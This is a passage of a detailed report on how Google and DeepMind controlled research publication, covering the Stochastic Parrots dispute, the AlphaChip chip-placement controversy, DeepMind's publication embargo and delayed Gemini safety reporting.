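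- *October*: Gebru told Dean about the draft. He replied that it wasn't his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department.
- *7 and 8 October*: Gebru submitted the paper for internal review, and approval came a day later, according to Vice. Her colleagues put the first approval in September, in a letter that VentureBeat (2020) reported. They said that an expert in the subject and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had both approved it.
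- *Late November*: Megan Kacholia, Bengio's boss, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November.
- *26 November*: Bengio read Gebru a document listing the paper's supposed faults. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her.
- *27 November*: Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper.
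- *30 November*: Kacholia asked her to confirm that the paper, or its connection to Google, would go.
- *1 December*: Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity.
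- *2 December*: Kacholia refused the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once. She cited parts of the message to the mailing list as behaviour unfit for a Google manager.

### Two accounts of the same events

Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff the next day. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full, along with Gebru's message to the mailing list. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had then submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He said a team from several departments found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. By his account, Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and the company accepted her resignation.

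Dean also wrote in his email that someone had approved the paper for submission. Both sides therefore agreed that the paper had been approved but disagreed about whether the approval was proper.

According to Vice, Gebru's colleagues responded with internal review data showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. If that is right, Google held Gebru to a two-week rule that it routinely let others break. The figure comes from people defending her, so it deserves some caution, but Google had the records to correct it. The colleagues also said that nearly 30 people had read the paper before formal review. Gebru wrote that she had told the public-relations and policy staff about it before she began, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

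Dean and the colleagues also disagreed about feedback. Dean wrote that Google had told the authors why the paper fell short. The colleagues said the authors got nothing in writing and no chance to revise, even though the final version wasn't due for more than a month. Gebru did hear objections read aloud from a confidential document, so Dean's statement is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the feedback lacked most of what would have made it useful. Google later said managers had limited the feedback partly because they feared she would spread the comments around the company.

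Whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her depends on whether a conditional offer to leave counts as a resignation. She had said that she would work out a leaving date if Google refused her terms, and Google chose an earlier date for her. Vice reports that California law treats this as a dismissal, and that Bengio knew of no resignation. Either way, Gebru lost her job a day after she asked who had objected to her paper.

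Outsiders still don't know who raised the objections. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, but Kacholia had told Gebru that product leaders and others found the work unacceptable. Some people at Google suspected a rivalry in which other responsible-AI groups with closer ties to product teams thought Gebru was intruding on their work. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. If it hadn't, Google could stop a paper without using that review, and fixing the review would not have prevented this dispute.

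Gebru had also previously clashed with management over harassment, promotions and the hiring of women. Other researchers told Simonite that managers often worried about AI papers but that authors could usually negotiate. Her case is therefore a poor guide to how Google treated the average critical paper. The memorisation paper, which contained a new and embarrassing result, was published with Google's approval after months of edits.

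### The paper's scientific weaknesses

Dean's most specific complaint was about energy. The paper had cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that one project by Google researchers had produced the equivalent of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. The project was a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many model designs and keeps the best. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred".

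He was right that the estimate was far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), the researchers who had run the search worked with others to recalculate it. Strubell's team had assumed that every trial used a large version of the model. The real search used a smaller version, which reduced the computation in each step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of training data, which reduced it by another factor of 8. Together, these corrections lower the estimate by a factor of about 18, from 284 tonnes to about 15. A total reduction close to a hundredfold requires another factor of about five, which presumably comes from hardware, since Strubell's team had also assumed a standard type of chip in an average American data centre.

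The estimate was also misleading because a search like this is a one-off project to find a better design, and most developers who train a model never run one. This search found a model about 1.3 times faster than its predecessor, so the energy saved by using that model would have offset some of the energy the search used.

However, the recalculation was published in April 2021, five months after Kacholia's order. It acknowledged that Google's original paper had spread the necessary details across several subsections, which made the true figure hard to work out. Gebru and her coauthors had cited the estimate that was available. Google was in a much better position to find the mistake, and a reviewer who knew the right number could have sent it to Gebru.

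Dean also complained more broadly that Gebru's team had ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review found that the team did mention several such efforts in the draft but argued that they hadn't gone far enough. Some later evidence favours Dean's optimism about energy. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports a possible 65-fold saving for developers who chose efficient models, chips and data centres within two years of the Transformer, the 2017 Google design behind most language models. Gebru's team wrote their survey in 2020 and could not have cited this paper, though later surveys should discuss it.

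Outside readers saw nothing scandalous in the draft. Julien Cornebise of University College London called it "very solid and well-researched", according to Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020). Another academic told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". The conference's reviewers accepted it. This is decent evidence that the paper was publishable, but it does little to show that the numbers were right, because reviewers of a survey seldom recalculate the figures it cites.

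According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document that Bengio read aloud also said that the paper treated some topics "casually", painted too bleak a picture, and overlooked that Google had "engineered" its own uses of language models to avoid the dangers the paper described. The last point would have been a strong reply if Google had published evidence for it, but without evidence, Gebru and her coauthors had no reason to include it.

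Dean said that Google wanted its internal review to rival that of a scientific journal. A journal that rejects a paper normally gives the authors written reasons, and they can then submit it elsewhere. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

The paper's faults justified asking for a revision, and there was time for one, but those faults don't explain Kacholia's order. One of its two options let the authors publish the paper unchanged as long as no Google names appeared on it, so the wrong carbon figure would have reached the same readers. Removing the names would have protected Google's reputation by keeping the company from seeming to endorse the paper, but it would not have made the paper more accurate.

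A fair argument for that aim is that many people would read criticism of BERT by five Google researchers as an admission by Google, and employers don't usually have to put their name to everything their staff write. But in that case, Google was objecting to who was making the argument. The paper drew on published research, so the company had no secret to protect.

The paper came out in 2021 without any Google affiliation and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as one of its authors. Mitchell said her real name had been removed because of a company order.

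### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination, according to Simonite's sources. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its systems, saying she had downloaded a large number of files and shared them with people outside the company. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the lockout lasted five weeks. Google fired her on 19 February.

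Google said a review had confirmed that Mitchell committed several violations of its code of conduct and security policies (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). These included "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", meaning that she had moved them out of the company's systems. Mitchell said most of the allegations were news to her (KTVZ, *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*). She wrote on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

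Google did not give Mitchell's research as a reason for firing her, so her case is different from Gebru's. Companies have good reason to forbid staff from taking colleagues' private data. But Google did not say in its statement what Mitchell took or who received it, so outsiders can't tell whether she did something serious or mainly collected her own notes. Such security rules also make it risky for employees to gather proof of mistreatment, a problem that whistleblower laws partly address.

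Google had now lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team in eleven weeks. Some researchers feared that managers would police their work more closely. Carlini still spoke up, sending his email about the lawyers' edits while Mitchell was locked out.

### The promised changes

On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean told staff that the company had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. Google didn't release the findings. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that Google would then streamline its process for publishing research, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures, hire more staff to work on retention, and tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals. Dean apologised for not handling the situation with more sensitivity.

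Dastin and Dave heard a recording of the staff meeting, at which Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide researchers through review. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that the company had to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

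Google also put ten teams that worked on responsible AI under one executive, Marian Croak. She reported to Dean, according to Grant and Bass (2021), and Dean was one of the two people who had stopped Gebru's paper.

A questionnaire can help researchers learn sooner whether their work needs extra review, and it can let the many papers that carry no risk skip that review. It doesn't limit what a lawyer or manager may ask for when a paper does get reviewed. None of the changes that reporters described gave authors a right to receive written comments, learn their reviewers' names or appeal. Gebru had asked for the first two.

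Simonite's reporting suggests that Google tightened control over some papers. Dean told researchers to expect firmer guidance on Google's research goals and priorities. A Google source said that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. This is compatible with Johnson's promise of less vetting for most papers, since harmless work would get through review more quickly while work close to the company's income would face more difficulty.

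There appear to be no public figures on how many papers Google's reviewers changed or stopped before and after the reforms, so nobody outside the company can say whether the reforms worked. Vendrov's and Nixon's names returned to the recommender paper in July 2021, just after Johnson's deadline, but this may be unrelated to the new rules. Google DeepMind's later embargo had more to do with competitors.

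The dispute hurt Google's relations with some AI researchers. Bengio left for Apple after working on AI at Google for 14 years. The conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, some academics refused to review Google's papers, and Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 research grant from the company. Dean acknowledged in May 2021 that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Mitchell had earlier told executives that publishing the paper would help show that Google could police itself.

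In April 2021, some of the founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. The footnote in the recommender paper, added about a year after the paper first appeared, gives a small part of that information.

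## Google's chip-design result and the internal paper that disputed it

In June 2021 *Nature* published a paper in which Google researchers reported that an AI system could lay out parts of a computer chip in hours, and at least as well as human engineers. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie led the work, and Jeff Dean was a coauthor. Other Google staff had already run experiments in which the system did less well. When they wrote a paper disputing the result, Google refused to let them publish it and fired one of them. Because the disputed claim was measurable, outsiders could test at least part of it.

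### Placing blocks on a chip

A chip contains large rectangular blocks called macros, many of which store data, and a much greater number of tiny components. Engineers usually place the macros before they place the tiny components and route the wires. Long wires slow a chip down and use power, but blocks too close together leave no room for wires.

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains the standard estimate of wire length. For each set of points that need connecting, a program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width to its height:

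length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Points at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 1) span 5 units horizontally and 4 vertically, which gives a length of 9. The program adds these lengths for the whole chip and looks for positions that make the total small.

Google's team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the program places the macros one at a time, after which a simpler method fills in the tiny components. The program receives a score only after both steps, and a lower "proxy cost" gives a higher score. The proxy cost is a quick estimate of how bad the layout is, and it combines wire length with measures of crowding among components and wires.

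The team also pre-trained the program on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours to place a new block. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) quotes the main claim in *Nature*, that the layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

The *Nature* paper also reported that its method beat two existing ones. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps blocks, sometimes accepting a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. RePlAce, from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), treats components as electric charges that push one another apart.

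Most of the test blocks came from Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and Google kept their designs secret. Markov also objects that the paper did not describe the human designers' qualifications or effort.

### Doubts inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager with a doctorate in chip-design software, had the job of judging whether Google could sell the system. Most of the public evidence about the internal argument comes from his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), the sworn account in his lawsuit against Google. He quotes at length from many emails, which he selected himself.

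In May 2020 Google compared the system with human engineers and two commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), the system beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with four ties.

Chatterjee seems to have had the same study in mind when he wrote to Dean that eight different versions of the system had produced its 13 first places. He said the team had adjusted the system to suit particular blocks but run the commercial tools on default settings. A third of one tool's runs had failed, and the team had counted them as losses without finding out why. If he is right, hiding the layouts' origins from the judges would not have made the contest fair, because the unequal treatment happened before the judging.

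Chatterjee's team ran its own experiments that summer and concluded that the commercial tools were competitive with Google's system. In October he emailed Dean, Goldie and Mirhoseini that simulated annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" reinforcement learning. A later study, meant to reconcile the two teams, found that the two methods did about equally well on most blocks, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded blocks. According to Chatterjee, a member of the *Nature* team reproduced these results.

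Google was also negotiating a cloud-computing deal with a company that sold chip-design software. Chatterjee valued the deal at about $120 million and feared that the company would sign because it wrongly believed Google had a revolutionary method. In one email, Goldie wrote that her team had no evidence either way on whether the system worked beyond Google's AI chips, and that it seemed safest to make no claim. Chatterjee thought saying so little would mislead the customer.

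Senior managers disagreed about Chatterjee's conduct. One accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Eli Collins, a vice president, thought the researchers hadn't cheated but were excited about early results and had perhaps hyped them. He called Chatterjee "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner, and Megan Kacholia agreed.

The team submitted its paper to *Nature* in November 2020, the same month that Google managers objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper. Chatterjee alleges that the submission did not go through Google's publication review and that *Nature*'s reviewers never saw his own team's results.

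### The rebuttal and the committee

Chatterjee, Sungmin Bae, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and others began writing their own paper in June 2021. They called it "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", a baseline being the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. They used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Chatterjee quotes two main results from the draft:

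- RePlAce produced 26% better wire length than reinforcement learning with about 100,000 times less computation.
- Reinforcement learning with 48 hours of pre-training and six more hours of work could not beat six hours of simulated annealing, even though it had practised on the same blocks.

The draft's explanation was that Google's program could put macros only at points on a coarse grid, which left small macros too far apart. On one IBM circuit, Google's method produced a wire length of 44.1, about 60% longer than RePlAce's 27.5.

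Yazdanbakhsh had taken his name off a report that preceded "Stronger Baselines" at the request of his manager, who had co-written the *Nature* paper. When he asked in June 2021 to be listed again, he wrote that he feared retaliation because the report's results were relevant to the *Nature* paper's claims. Chatterjee alleges that the manager later told Yazdanbakhsh he had missed a promotion partly because he spent so much time on "Stronger Baselines".

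In November 2021, the group asked for permission to publish. Jay Yagnik, a vice president who reported to Dean, set up a committee to consider the request. Its chairman, Jon Orwant, also worked under Dean. Goldie and colleagues call the committee independent, but Chatterjee objected at the time that such a committee couldn't be. He says Yagnik refused to change it.

The committee rejected the paper in early 2022. According to a sworn declaration by Orwant, which Goldie and colleagues quote, the committee found that the draft's claims and conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". It also reasoned that another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results, which cast doubt on the draft's much worse results for the same system. Goldie's team had sent the committee one-line scripts that, they say, made the system perform far better than in the draft and beat the draft's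 annealing baseline.

This is a serious scientific objection, because if a one-line script was enough to reverse the result, Chatterjee's group had run the system badly and should not have published those numbers. But Goldie and colleagues give no figures for what the scripts produced. Another team's reproduction shows that the system can achieve the results in *Nature*, but not that a well-run annealing program would do worse.

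A draft became public on 28 March 2022, according to slides by Cheng and colleagues. Chatterjee says that he didn't leak it.

### Chatterjee's dismissal and lawsuit

By then Google had fired Chatterjee. He had told the company that he would take the matter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the board of its parent company if the committee refused the paper. Google fired him after the committee refused it, according to Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings (updated)*, which cites the New York Times.

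Google had given him a written warning in April 2021, after a complaint to human resources. The warning accused him of criticising another team in an unprofessional tone and of making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". It also said he had called the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. The warning lowered his performance rating and barred him from promotion that year.

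Goldie and colleagues say that Chatterjee was no whistleblower. They quote a declaration by Courtney Laster, who handled the human-resources case, that he suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence for it. Chatterjee denies this too, and says that Laster's department never asked him why he suspected fraud. If Chatterjee, a more senior colleague, suspected Goldie and Mirhoseini of fraud for years without proof, they had a real grievance, even if he was right about the chips.

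Chatterjee sued in May 2022 under a California law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. The law does not cover scientific disagreement as such, so he argues in his complaint that the claims about the system could defraud shareholders and the cloud customer. He also states that he is not suing over Google's refusal to publish. Using the word "fraud" brought his objections closer to legal protection, but Google had disciplined him for using it.

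In July 2023 a judge tentatively rejected Google's request to dismiss his claims, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Such a ruling lets a case continue without deciding whose account is true. No verdict or settlement appears to have been made public since.

### The first outside test

Google released code for the system in January 2022. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at UCSD found that parts were missing, so they worked out what those parts did and wrote their own versions. They presented their results at a conference in 2023. On modern public designs, simulated annealing and commercial software both outperformed Google's code.

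Kahng had reviewed the original paper for *Nature* and written an admiring commentary to accompany it, urging others to replicate the results. He later withdrew the commentary. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that its editors were investigating. The *Nature* authors had already defended their work in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), pointing out that Google had manufactured chips with the system's layouts and was running them in its data centres.

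*Nature* finished a second round of review in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which one of its editors wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Google also released a pre-trained version of the system under the name AlphaChip.

Markov wrote that the addendum dealt with none of the major concerns, and that its one new result came from another secret TPU block. Google hadn't revealed which circuits it had used to pre-train the released model, so he thought some test circuits might be among them.

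*That Chip Has Sailed* was the authors' reply to both Markov and the UCSD team. They made four main complaints about the UCSD test:

- It left out pre-training. They compared this to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, on a version that had never seen a game.
- It used 26 processes to try out layouts, against 512 in the *Nature* paper, and 8 graphics processors, against 16.
- It stopped training before the system had finished learning.
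- It used older chip technologies, with feature sizes of 45 and 12 nanometres, while the *Nature* paper used less than 7.

The complaint about pre-training is strong, because the method was meant to learn from earlier blocks. It doesn't apply to "Stronger Baselines", which did pre-train the system.

Goldie and colleagues also listed where Google had used AlphaChip's layouts, including 10 blocks in one generation of TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. They argued that Google wouldn't put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper. The layouts' use in these chips is good evidence that Google's chip engineers found them useful, but it doesn't show that annealing or a well-tuned commercial tool would have done worse on the same blocks.

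Nearly everyone in the argument had something at stake. The *Nature* authors were defending their best-known work. Kahng had helped create RePlAce, one of the methods Google said it had beaten. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had coauthored the draft "Stronger Baselines". According to Goldie and colleagues, he disclosed neither fact in an article that treats the draft as independent confirmation.

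### The retest with pre-training

The UCSD team repeated its study to answer these complaints, and a journal accepted the new version in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review. The team used Google's pre-trained AlphaChip, raised the number of layout processes from 26 to 256, trained for twice as long as recommended and added 7-nanometre designs. It still used 8 graphics processors, citing a paper by Google researchers that recommended this set-up. It cited the same paper to argue that more layout processes would speed up training without improving the result.

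The researchers first checked that they were running AlphaChip properly. On the one chip design Google had made public, their runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google reported for its own runs. Simulated annealing did better than both, at 0.750.

They then tried three designs in three technologies each. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and some version of Google's method did in the other three. Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases. But by the team's count, AlphaChip did better than annealing on total timing violations, which measure how far signals miss their deadlines, in six cases.

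One of AlphaChip's worst cases was BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, in a 7-nanometre technology:

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Total timing violations (nanoseconds) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | 9.8 |
| RePlAce | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Commercial tool | 6.10 | 240 | 0.65 |
| Human experts | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 |

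AlphaChip's designers rewarded it for lowering the proxy cost. Here it reached 0.908, much better than the human experts' 1.186, but its chip was worse, with wires 36% longer. On a smaller processor in the same technology, AlphaChip's wires were shorter than the human experts', at 1.01 metres against 1.18.

The team tested how well the proxy cost predicted final quality by ranking 30 layouts of that smaller processor on both and comparing the rankings. The correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for the two measures of timing. Goldie and colleagues had already answered a similar finding by saying that such weak correlations are common in machine learning and that language models also train on an imperfect target. That is true, but they had claimed improvements in final chip quality in *Nature*, so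 a weak link between proxy cost and final quality matters more here.

Pre-training helped less than Google had suggested. On the smaller processor, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. On an enlarged design with 532 macros, though, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with pre-training. This supports Goldie's argument that leaving out pre-training was a real flaw in the first test. Annealing still produced wires about 12% shorter than AlphaChip's on that design, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

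The team behind the new study had improved its annealing program with a technique from 1994, so the study is better evidence about which method works best now than about whether the *Nature* authors treated their 2021 baseline fairly. The team also could not test the TPU blocks behind Google's main claims. Google developed its method on its own chips, and the method may work better on them than on public designs.

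As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by anyone outside Google. *Nature* has not retracted the paper, which carries an addendum. Researchers continue to work on using reinforcement learning for chip placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but as slow to learn from its attempts. It proposes fixing this by learning from human experts' layouts.

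### Wrong or inconvenient

A company may block a rebuttal because the rebuttal is wrong or because it is embarrassing, and can give the same explanation either way. Google said the experiments in "Stronger Baselines" didn't support the paper's conclusions. The later UCSD results make the draft's general conclusion more plausible, at least for public designs. They can't show that the committee misjudged the draft, because a correct conclusion can come from badly run experiments.

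The way Google made its decision gives some reason for suspicion, though it doesn't make the committee's scientific objection wrong. The committee's chairman worked under an author of the paper that the draft criticized, and Google refused to publish the draft instead of submitting it to a journal for peer review. If Chatterjee is right that the *Nature* paper skipped internal review, Google also applied a stricter check to the criticism than to the original claim.

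Google could settle much of the question by releasing material it already has. The one-line scripts and their results would show whether Chatterjee's group had run the system badly. The TPU blocks, or versions altered to protect Google's designs, would let outsiders compare AlphaChip with annealing on the chips it was built for. Google has a legitimate reason to keep its chip designs secret, and its licences for commercial tools forbid it to publish comparisons with those tools. But the draft's main comparisons were with simulated annealing and RePlAce, which those licences don't cover, and 17 of the draft's test circuits were already public.

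## Google DeepMind's embargo and the competitive reason for silence

Google objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper and the chip-design rebuttal on the grounds that they weren't good enough to publish. From 2023, its managers had another reason to hold papers back, because competitors were reading them.

### Products before papers

Jeff Dean had long run Google's AI research much like a university department, and his staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told them at a quarterly meeting that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share a paper only after turning the work into a product. Two people who knew about the meeting gave this account to the Washington Post, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

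Dean had good grounds for the complaint, since ChatGPT was built on Google's Transformer design. But his rule of publishing papers after the product is released suits inventions better than unwelcome findings. A finding that a model gives biased answers never becomes a product, so the rule doesn't set a date for publishing it. It is unclear how Google meant to treat such papers.

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the merged lab would work with "greater speed" and make decisions more simply. Until then, DeepMind had been known mainly for research. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures reported by the European startup news site Sifted. The merged lab also built Gemini, so its leaders were now responsible for a commercial product that their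 researchers might criticise.

### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. These were in addition to the six-month wait for "strategic" papers. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the report, says researchers also had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper now.

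The scientists said that DeepMind had held back:

- papers with sensitive information about how Gemini works
- comparisons in which Gemini did worse than competing models
- a paper about a vulnerability in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look hostile

Information about how Gemini works is an ordinary trade secret. The ChatGPT paper is harder to explain that way, because a flaw in a competitor's product would have been good news for Google. If the account is right, DeepMind's managers used the same review to consider both how a paper would look and what competitors could learn from it.

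ITdaily reports that DeepMind said it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A person close to the lab told the Financial Times that the changes would save researchers from spending time on papers that had no chance of approval. Such early refusals also leave less evidence behind, as with Google's sensitive-topics review.

The person also denied that DeepMind blocks papers about security flaws. The lab publishes them under a responsible-disclosure policy, under which researchers first tell the affected company and give it time to fix the flaw. In November 2023, about 90 days after telling OpenAI, DeepMind staff including Nicholas Carlini published a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data. So DeepMind did not ban all such papers, though it may still have blocked another one.

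The Financial Times's sources were mostly anonymous, and nobody has released the papers they described. Carlini, who had objected to lawyers' edits at Google in 2021, made a similar complaint under his own name a month before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google because getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult". He had published only through his "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say".

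He gave no examples, because he saw no strong public interest in the details of his internal complaints. He also didn't say that competition was the cause. He objected to papers that read like press releases or legal briefs, which suggests that the older reputational and legal checks still bothered him. An outsider reading his publication list would have seen a productive researcher at an open lab. A junior colleague with the same findings might not have been able to get them published.

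Carlini was joining Anthropic, a Google competitor. He believed that its leaders kept their methods for training models and building products private, but treated safety research as something to publish, since no company should compete on safety. He admitted that he had received special assurances and wrote that nobody should trust a company completely. The policy he described would let researchers publish most security flaws while protecting most of what a competitor could copy.

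### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Companies also report safety tests in model cards, documents that describe how they built and tested a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. They also promised to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government AI safety institutes, had helped test the models.

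Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, they also complained that the card had no real detail about outside testing and that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

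DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered the question about the institute but not the complaint that the safety report was late. Google had called the March version a "preview", and in May it said a detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Their definition makes more sense for a safety report, because people who used the preview faced the same risks whatever Google called it.

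Nothing public shows that Google was hiding a bad result. The delay would have been the same if the team had launched the model first and written up its tests afterwards. Other companies were also disclosing less. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. The missing detail looks more like the result of a general hurry to release models than a problem with Gemini.

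### Reorganisation in 2026

There appears to be no public report that Google lifted or shortened the embargo in 2026, but DeepMind's leadership and organization changed that year. In August, Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Dean left Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes engineers who thought the lab was losing its independence. Google said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy".

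Later that month it emerged that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that this brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Some staff feared the move would reduce the team's independence and make it less able to identify risks in new models. Google rejected these fears, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. In 2024 Google had moved responsible-AI teams in the other direction, into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. If that was a good reason in 2024, moving the team out of DeepMind has the drawback of taking it further from that work. It also places people who look for faults in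 Gemini in the part of Google that deals with governments.

In September, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum where their researchers and outsiders can work on big questions about AI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public, but this doesn't necessarily change who approves a paper.

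### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can count the papers a lab publishes, though they can't see which ones it holds back. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to help pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

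Many AI papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. On this measure the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Google and DeepMind, which the study counts together, had 969, or nearly two-thirds of the companies' total.

The team also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that appear once people use a product. It found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table gives the study's counts by topic and each count as a share of all the generative-AI papers from that group.

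| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
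| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

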